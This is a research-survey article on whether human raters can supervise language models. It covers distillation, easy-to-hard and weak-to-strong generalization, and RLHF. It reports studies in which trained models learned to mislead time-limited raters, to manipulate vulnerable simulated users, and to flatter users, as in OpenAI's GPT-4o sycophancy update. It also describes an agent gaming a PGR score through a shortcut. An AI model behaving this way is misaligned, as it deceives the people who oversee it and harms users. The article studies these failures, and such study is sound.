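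The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. It claimed that actor-critic methods use a single critic while REINFORCE uses a separate one for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. It also claimed that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", while REINFORCE learns them separately. The policy is the rule for choosing actions and the actor is the component that applies it, so there aren't two things to learn. The answer's first sentence treats them as the same thing, so a patient rater who had never heard of either method could have noticed the contradiction. Gudibande and colleagues judged the whole answer inaccurate.

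### Missed errors or missing prompts

The raters' verdicts and the benchmark scores could differ for two reasons. Raters may have missed errors in the answers they read, which is a scoring problem that better raters might fix. Or those answers may have been about as good as ChatGPT's, and the models failed at tasks that the 255 prompts left out. In that case, the mistake would be extrapolating from those prompts to other tasks, and even perfect raters would not have found the problem.

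For programming, missing prompts are certainly part of the explanation. The researchers removed every coding prompt from the rating task because crowdworkers can't reliably review code, so no rating could have revealed the models' weakness on HumanEval. Coding is not a rare use, since it made up 16% of the 50 ShareGPT queries that the researchers sorted by type.

The study doesn't show whether the raters missed many factual errors or saw few. Gudibande and colleagues think raters missed errors, arguing that style easily deceives crowdworkers who lack expertise or time. The actor-critic answer shows that the models made errors of this kind, and in a different experiment, Friedman and colleagues' participants accepted many wrong answers. But Gudibande and colleagues report no fact-check of the answers their own raters read, so nobody knows how many wrong answers those raters approved. The prompts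 may also have given the models few chances to get facts wrong. In the ShareGPT sample, 31% of the queries asked for a piece of writing and only 16% were general questions, though the rated prompts may have had a different mix.

GPT-4's ratings favored ChatGPT more strongly than the crowdworkers' did on the same prompts. The crowdworkers may therefore have overlooked something, but GPT-4's ratings may also have reflected something other than accuracy. Adjusting the ratings for length and format would show how much style swayed the raters, but it wouldn't count errors. For that, experts would have to check the facts in both answers to each prompt and compare the results with the raters' choices.

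### Distillation since 2023

Researchers often call this kind of training distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. Since 2025, many have trained students on reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its final answer. Imitating these traces has produced large gains on difficult problems.

The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned open models on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), one of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error (reinforcement learning) for more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0%. Imitation also did better on programming problems, scoring 57.2% compared with 40.2% for reinforcement learning.

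In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million traces and raised its average over 12 benchmarks from 24.0 to 55.3. They had set aside four of the benchmarks while developing the training data, which makes those four a fairer test. Scores rose steeply on three of them (from 8.0 to 53.3 on the 2025 AIME, for example). The fourth was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and there the score fell from 12.7 to 10.2.

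These results rule out any general claim that imitation teaches only style. They fit the 2023 study's advice better than its title, since Gudibande and colleagues argued that improving base models would help more than adding imitation data. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a case in which 1,000 questions with reasoning traces were enough for a 32-billion-parameter student model to beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that traces reliably helped students with 7 billion parameters or more, while smaller ones often produced long reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. That threshold may not be fixed, because *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports a score of 83.3 on the 2025 AIME for a 4-billion-parameter student.

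Style and ability are also harder to separate in a reasoning trace. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a model trained on R1's outputs used logical connectors and human-sounding phrases much as R1 does, and suggests that R1's way of reasoning is itself more effective. Copying ChatGPT's bulleted lists doesn't supply a missing fact, but a model that copies the habit of rechecking doubtful steps may catch a mistake in its algebra.

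Facts remain a weak point for models trained only by distillation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models with the models they started from, on two sets of factual questions. Average accuracy fell in all five, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. The largest drop was in an 8-billion-parameter student of R1, which fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on one of the sets. A language model marked the answers and could accept different wordings, so format is a less likely explanation here than in 2023. The same student scored 50.4% on the 2024 AIME in DeepSeek's tests, far above GPT-4o, so judging it by its mathematics would not have revealed its weakness on facts. Yao and colleagues also tested four models whose developers had added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on traces, and all four improved on both sets.

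A correct final answer can also hide errors in the reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found that student models trained on medical reasoning gave more accurate final answers but made more errors in their individual steps. The error rate rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points in most kinds of step, and by more in steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would record an improvement, but a doctor who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer would have worse evidence than before.

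The 2023 finding about ability therefore applies to the weaker base models of that time, trained to imitate conversations broadly. The finding about raters is separate, because the later gains were measured on benchmarks with checkable answers and don't show that crowdworkers could tell a student model that solves problems from one that only writes as if it could.

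## Whether training on easy or familiar tasks carries over to harder ones

People might be able to train a model to give correct answers that they can't judge. A developer would collect verdicts only on tasks that raters judge well, and rely on the model to meet the same standard on other tasks. If this works, the company with the customer-service assistant doesn't need raters who understand insurance, because training on good verdicts about ordinary questions would improve the insurance answers too. Several experiments support this approach, but the results depend heavily on how the hard tasks differ from the easy ones.

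### New raters and new tasks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the early evidence, which came from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained by RLHF. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

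The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, without correction for chance. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters, who supplied no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers then split the training raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of raters they were trained on and 69.6% of those of new raters, so they had learned little that was specific to individual raters.

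These results show that the training carried over to new raters who judged the same kind of prompt, but both groups of raters could have made the same mistake. For example, OpenAI had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging from their ratings.

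The evidence on new tasks is thinner. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little involved code, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in French. Ouyang and colleagues chose prompts that showed this behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They note that the answer in their code example wasn't quite right, and that the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The model also did badly on questions with a false premise. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises.

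RLHF also lowered the model's scores below GPT-3's on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and on translation from French. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into RLHF. This made little difference to raters' preferences, so their verdicts on customers' prompts hardly showed which version had lost more.

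### Training on easy questions

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of difficulty directly. They used four sets of questions with known answers, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways. Six reflected what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. For example, word problems with two or three steps counted as easy, and those with six to eleven counted as hard. The seventh was how hard a question was for other language models.

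Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a base model from Meta. They either put eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, fitted a simple classifier to its internal activations, or fine-tuned it on 160 examples. The examples were all easy or all hard, and the test questions were all hard. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

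supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

Suppose a model answers 40% of the hard questions correctly with no examples, 50% with hard examples and 48% with easy ones. The easy examples produce 80% of the improvement that the hard examples do, but the model still gets 52% of the hard questions wrong.

In most of the experiments, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. On the science questions, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. Recovery fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

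Training on easy examples can even work better than training on hard ones, because people label easy examples more accurately. Hase and colleagues simulated this by making 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels wrong. Models trained on the easy questions then answered hard questions more accurately than models trained on the hard ones.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) tested whether the ability to judge carries over to harder problems, which is closer to what happens in RLHF. It trained an evaluator on mathematics problems from the easiest three of five difficulty levels, then used it as the reward model for training on harder ones. The resulting model could outperform models trained on solutions or final answers from all five levels.

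### Difficult for whom?

A year later, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They defined difficulty by how language models perform, using existing results from more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks. To these they fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

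Here θ is the language model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The probability of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and about 12% when the difficulty is two units above the ability. The researchers estimated β for every question and sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They then fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

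Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the ones used for training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on the next-easiest groups but deteriorated quickly on the harder half. On ARC, the school science questions that Hase and colleagues had also used, training on one difficulty group made almost no difference to accuracy on any other. On the arithmetic word problems, Alibaba's Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Meta's Llama models mostly showed none. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made a model less accurate than before. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was also poor, and on the reasoning benchmark BBH, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones.

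Questions that people find hard were often not hard for models. Of all the human measures of difficulty, answer length in a set of competition mathematics problems had the strongest correlation with difficulty for models (β), at 0.56. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with β in the arithmetic word problems but −0.08 in the competition problems. Kordi and colleagues therefore argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer, because many of their "hard" questions were easy for models.

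That criticism of the earlier work is fair as a claim about models, but human difficulty is the relevant kind for raters because it determines where their verdicts are reliable. The two studies also measured different things. Hase and colleagues reported how much of the benefit of training on hard examples could be recovered by training on easy ones, while Kordi and colleagues reported the change from the model's original accuracy. If no training helps on a benchmark, the second measure shows zero transfer, but there is no benefit for easy examples to recover. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, which may have left less for further training to improve. And a tenth of the ARC questions is only 117 examples.

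The training method may also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training Qwen models on simpler problems improved their results on more complex ones under every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used. The training method can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also used fine-tuning and still recovered at least 70% of the gap on three of their four question sets.

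The same paper found almost no transfer, or negative transfer, when the model had to apply a familiar procedure to a problem represented differently. Untested cases can therefore differ from the training data in ways other than difficulty. The company's insurance questions may be no harder than its ordinary ones, but they concern a different subject and depend on different documents, and these results on difficulty don't show how much those differences matter.

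### Supervisors that make mistakes

The easy-to-hard experiments mostly assumed that the easy labels were right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the supervisor is often wrong. They used a small language model in place of human raters and a larger one in place of a future system more capable than people:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels and measured its accuracy.
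2. The small model labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned the large model on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on gold labels, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) writes out as

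PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the student is the large model trained on the small one's labels, and the ceiling is the copy trained on gold labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied every one of its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0.

The students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to also reward the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradicted the supervisor. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

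On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best first move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Results improved when the researchers worked in smaller steps, using the small model to train a slightly larger one, which then labelled examples for the next, and so on up to the largest.

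The third task was reward modelling, or predicting raters' preferences. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%. Training the student beforehand to predict the text of the conversations, without the raters' preferences, raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The students did worst at the task closest to how real assistants are trained. The gold labels for that task were human raters' preferences, so any mistake the raters shared would have counted as correct. Even a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 100% would have shown only that the student predicted those preferences as well as a model of its size could.

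Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic have since improved on these figures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then gave the problem to AI agents, which found a method that reached 0.97. That method also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second one they found worked on mathematics and failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they elicited the model's own preferences poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of asking for them.

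### Why a flawed supervisor might be enough

Burns et al. and Hase et al. explain their results much as Gudibande et al. explained theirs, by proposing that fine-tuning mostly draws on what a model learned in its original training. Here that would include some internal representation of whether an answer is correct, so the labels only have to show that the developer wants correct answers. A few easy or slightly inaccurate labels may be enough for this, just as a chemist could tell from a few examples which kind of question an examiner had in mind without learning any chemistry from them.

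Some of the evidence fits this well. Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, but they improved its answers almost as much as ten college questions did. Burns and colleagues also found that larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although all of them were trained to reproduce their supervisors' labels. The mistakes apparently matched nothing that the larger models already represented, so they were harder to learn than the correct rule.

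On this account, supervision fails if the model lacks the relevant knowledge, as the models that imitated ChatGPT often did. It can also fail if the supervisor's mistakes are easy to learn. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. During training, the student's accuracy on the gold labels rose and then fell, because it had begun to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and on how closely training fits the student to the supervisor's labels.

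Human raters may be worse supervisors than small models in this respect, because language models learn from text that people wrote and a capable one can probably predict what people will get wrong. It might then easily learn to give the answers that raters approve of instead of the correct ones. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments capture this only partly, since nobody had trained their large models to predict the mistakes of small ones, and that their results may therefore be too favourable.

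Training on easy labels could also teach a classifier to detect something other than correctness, if that other feature is more prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that need either no labels or only easy ones. One method fitted a classifier to a model's activations using true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to a harder task, judging pairs of solutions to arithmetic word problems in which one solution was correct and the other was not. The researchers altered one solution in each pair at random, by adding punctuation, changing the tense, or mentioning that somebody agreed with it. These changes were unrelated to correctness, but the most prominent of them made the methods less accurate.

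Canavan and colleagues repeated the test with statements by politicians and other public statements from a fact-checking website. Most methods separated the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether they were true. They also tested the methods on a mix of mathematics and value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the value judgements, but none did this reliably. They argue that the usual tests are too easy, because no feature in them is more prominent than truth and every question has a definite answer. Their test of easy training was rather narrow, since comparing numbers is very different from judging political statements, and a wider range of easy examples might work better.

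### Hard questions that nobody can answer

All these researchers needed trusted answers to the hard questions so they could measure success. Hase and colleagues note that their results therefore cover only questions that people could answer reliably, and may not hold for something like an unsolved scientific problem.

Burns and colleagues also used gold labels to develop their methods, checking their results against them many times, though they kept their largest model and about half of the language benchmarks out of this process. They calculated that stopping training when accuracy on the gold labels peaked would have raised PGR by 15 points on the language tasks and about 5 points on reward modelling, but a developer without gold labels wouldn't know when to stop.

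The agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment depended on gold labels even more. They couldn't see the labels, but they could submit unlimited sets of predictions and received a PGR score for each. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it could score well without using the supervisor. The researchers recognised the shortcut and kept mathematics out of the main search. Such a search would have no score to guide it on questions that nobody can answer.

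The methods may have worked partly because the test questions had known answers. If people can answer a question, the text that models learn from probably contains answers to it or to similar ones. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that their test questions were in Llama 2's training data. Burns and colleagues think their models had very likely been trained on science questions like those in one of their benchmarks. They also think that knowledge nobody has written down might be harder to draw out.

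One experiment with images partly answers this objection. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a newer model that had learned from unlabelled pictures, and the newer model became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. But people can recognise what is in the pictures, so they could check the results of this task too.

Using these methods on questions that nobody can answer is therefore an extrapolation, and more experiments on questions with known answers can support it only indirectly. Developers could get closer to a direct test by recording a model's predictions on questions that will be answered later, such as the result of a laboratory experiment that is still running, and checking them when the answers arrive. Burns and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. This could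 expose some errors, but a model that had learned to predict what raters approve might also pass.

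## Models trained on human approval

RLHF rewards whatever raters are likely to approve, so it rewards an error they overlook as much as a correct answer. A criterion that separated good outputs from bad ones before training can become much worse at doing so afterwards, even if raters apply it exactly as before.

### How training changes what approval means

Suppose raters judge a model's answers to ordinary questions. Of every 100 answers, 60 are correct, 30 contain an error the raters notice, and 10 contain an error they miss. The raters approve 70 answers, of which 60 are correct, so their approval is a fair sign of quality. The developer then trains the model until it gives only answers the raters approve. If the ratio of correct answers to missed errors stays at six to one, about 86 answers in 100 are now correct and 14 contain an error the raters miss. The table adds a set of hard questions,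 which the model got right only 10 times in 100 before this training.

| Questions | Training | Correct | Noticed error | Missed error | Wrong answers that raters approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before | 60 | 30 | 10 | 10 of 40 |
| Ordinary | After | 86 | 0 | 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Hard | Before | 10 | 70 | 20 | 20 of 90 |
| Hard | After | 33 | 0 | 67 | 67 of 67 |

Training improves the model on both sets of questions. But the raters, who caught at least three-quarters of the wrong answers before training, now catch none. On the hard questions, they approve 100 answers, and 67 of those are wrong.

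Correct answers and errors that raters miss earn the same reward, so the ratio between them can change during training. Correctness may even fall while approval rises if the model can produce convincing wrong answers more easily than correct ones. If correct answers are easier to produce, training on flawed raters' approval may still yield a much better model.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Crowdworkers' ratings of translation systems became less reliable in a similar way over several years, as developers removed the garbled sentences that crowdworkers could spot. RLHF can have the same effect on ratings of a single model in one training run. If the company with the customer-service assistant measured its raters' false approvals before such a run, the result shows how often they missed errors that the model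 made by accident. The errors that remain after training are the ones that raters approved, so the earlier rate may not hold even for the same questions.

### An experiment with time-limited raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with gold labels. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. On APPS, a programming benchmark, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

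The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models against three different rewards. For the reading task, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as one rater's verdicts did with another's (0.63), and more closely than actual correctness did (0.49).

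The raters were more skilled than typical crowd workers. For reading, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in that time. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which version they were reading.

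| Task and reward | Change in approval | False approvals, before and after | Wrong verdicts overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The rate of false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's summary gives these as percentages), a relative increase of about 60% in both cases. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model.

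The raters kept trying after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds, against 540). Error rates rose for most raters in each of the three set-ups (71%, 76% and 90%), so the result was not produced by a few gullible people.

When the researchers trained the models on gold labels instead, correctness rose and the models misled raters far less often. The difference therefore came from what the reward counted as success, not from reinforcement learning alone.

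Before RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and some contained invented statistics that raters found persuasive. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its layout was clear enough for the rater to spot a missing condition. The program written after RLHF passed only 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow its logic, wrote three tests, and saw it pass them all.

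Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their detector did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Testing human raters with planted errors may have the same weakness, because raters who catch the errors a researcher inserts could still miss the ones that training has favoured.

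### What the reward model could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the experiment's code and argued that much of the effect came from faults in the set-up. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

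During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. Without that information, a model can only guess and then defend its guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

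The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task.

They fixed one set-up, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. In the original experiment, they estimate, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. When they cut the stories again while keeping the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the predicted reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original model learned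 so little about the task, while the slight decline depended on the older model or prompts.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. Their repaired model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how many of those answers people would approve. As in the example with 100 answers, RLHF can raise both accuracy and false approvals, so a large gain in accuracy does not show that raters can still catch the remaining errors.

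The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that someone with only a few minutes can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the article is a fair imitation of such a person. They said they had neither told the models to deceive nor rewarded deception as such. They added that common training software shortens texts, and that many companies, unlike the largest laboratories, may lack the computing power to avoid this. They accepted that people could disagree about where unintended deception begins. The critics answer that the paper never mentions these limits.

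The raters had the whole passage and still approved more wrong answers after RLHF, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for a developer whose reward model can read the source text. The experiment more closely resembles the case of a company that trains its assistant on quick verdicts from people who haven't read the help pages.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

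The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial products. OpenAI described one such case in 2025, involving sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or question them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its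 main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its pre-release checks included no test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' favourable verdicts than to the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

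By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none measured whether the model agreed with users when it shouldn't. OpenAI also admitted that personal advice was not a primary focus, although people were using ChatGPT for it far more than a year earlier. Unwarranted agreement can do particular harm in those conversations. An average that included all the other uses could hide the problem, just as a low overall defect rate could hide wrong answers about a recalled product.

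Rating more conversations would not have been enough to reveal the sycophancy. Users in the A/B test may well have asked for personal advice, but they were judging answers that flattered them. Someone who asks whether to send an angry letter to a relative and reads that the anger is justified can press thumbs-up at once, but will find out how the relative reacts only after sending it. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy, and that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

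OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also promised to value hands-on testing more, to consider an opt-in trial before some releases, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight in feedback. A sycophancy test helps only with a failure that OpenAI already knows about, while testers who can stop a launch because something seems wrong might also catch one that nobody has identified yet.

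### Paid annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from annotators, whom a developer pays to judge outputs, and feedback from users. They doubt that the experiment by Wen and colleagues provides much evidence about ordinary training on annotators' feedback, whatever happens when models are trained on users' feedback.

There are good reasons to expect training on users' verdicts to differ from training on annotators' verdicts. A developer can give annotators instructions, sources and more time, and can check their verdicts against gold labels. Users know what they wanted, which annotators have to guess. But users also judge answers about their own opinions and conduct, while annotators usually have nothing to gain from a particular answer. The model also interacts directly with the user who will judge it, so it can adapt to that person.

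Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. (Carroll is also one of the three critics.) The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. If the company drew 300 conversations with a population like that, it would expect only about six to involve a vulnerable user. If it had ordinary raters play customers, it might see none. Simulated users can't show how often real people would reward manipulation, but the study shows that good behaviour towards most users need not extend to the rest.

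*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) gives the distinction some support by comparing three large collections of human preferences. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compared models on their own questions. Community Alignment was designed to record diverse values and used annotators in five countries.

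A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, its decisions about inappropriate agreement matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
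|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than website users did. But when the stakes were high, the crowdworkers' preference nearly vanished, while the website users' preference doubled. When a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was invalid, website users favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points and crowdworkers by 3.4. The collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the type of rater may not fully explain these differences. Community Alignment's small margins suggest that how a developer recruits and instructs annotators also matters.

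Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than many people assume and often appropriate, since many of the users' claims were valid. Training could still turn this preference into a problem. If most users in the training data are right, a model would earn nearly the same reward for always agreeing as for agreeing only when the user is right. It could learn either behavior, and the difference would appear only when a user was wrong.

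### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy persisted after OpenAI's rollback. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or were illegal. The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues also found that even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair the damage.

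Users may penalise a model that resists them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions while a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers. The model was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% without special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. Nearly 400 people then each used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss public policy or improve an email. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the version without special instructions did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones.

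A developer who relied on those ratings would reject the version that best withstood pressure. But the participants weren't asking factual questions, so they had little chance to see that advantage. They may also have disliked the manner of a model instructed to point out flaws, and a developer could perhaps soften that manner without losing accuracy. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

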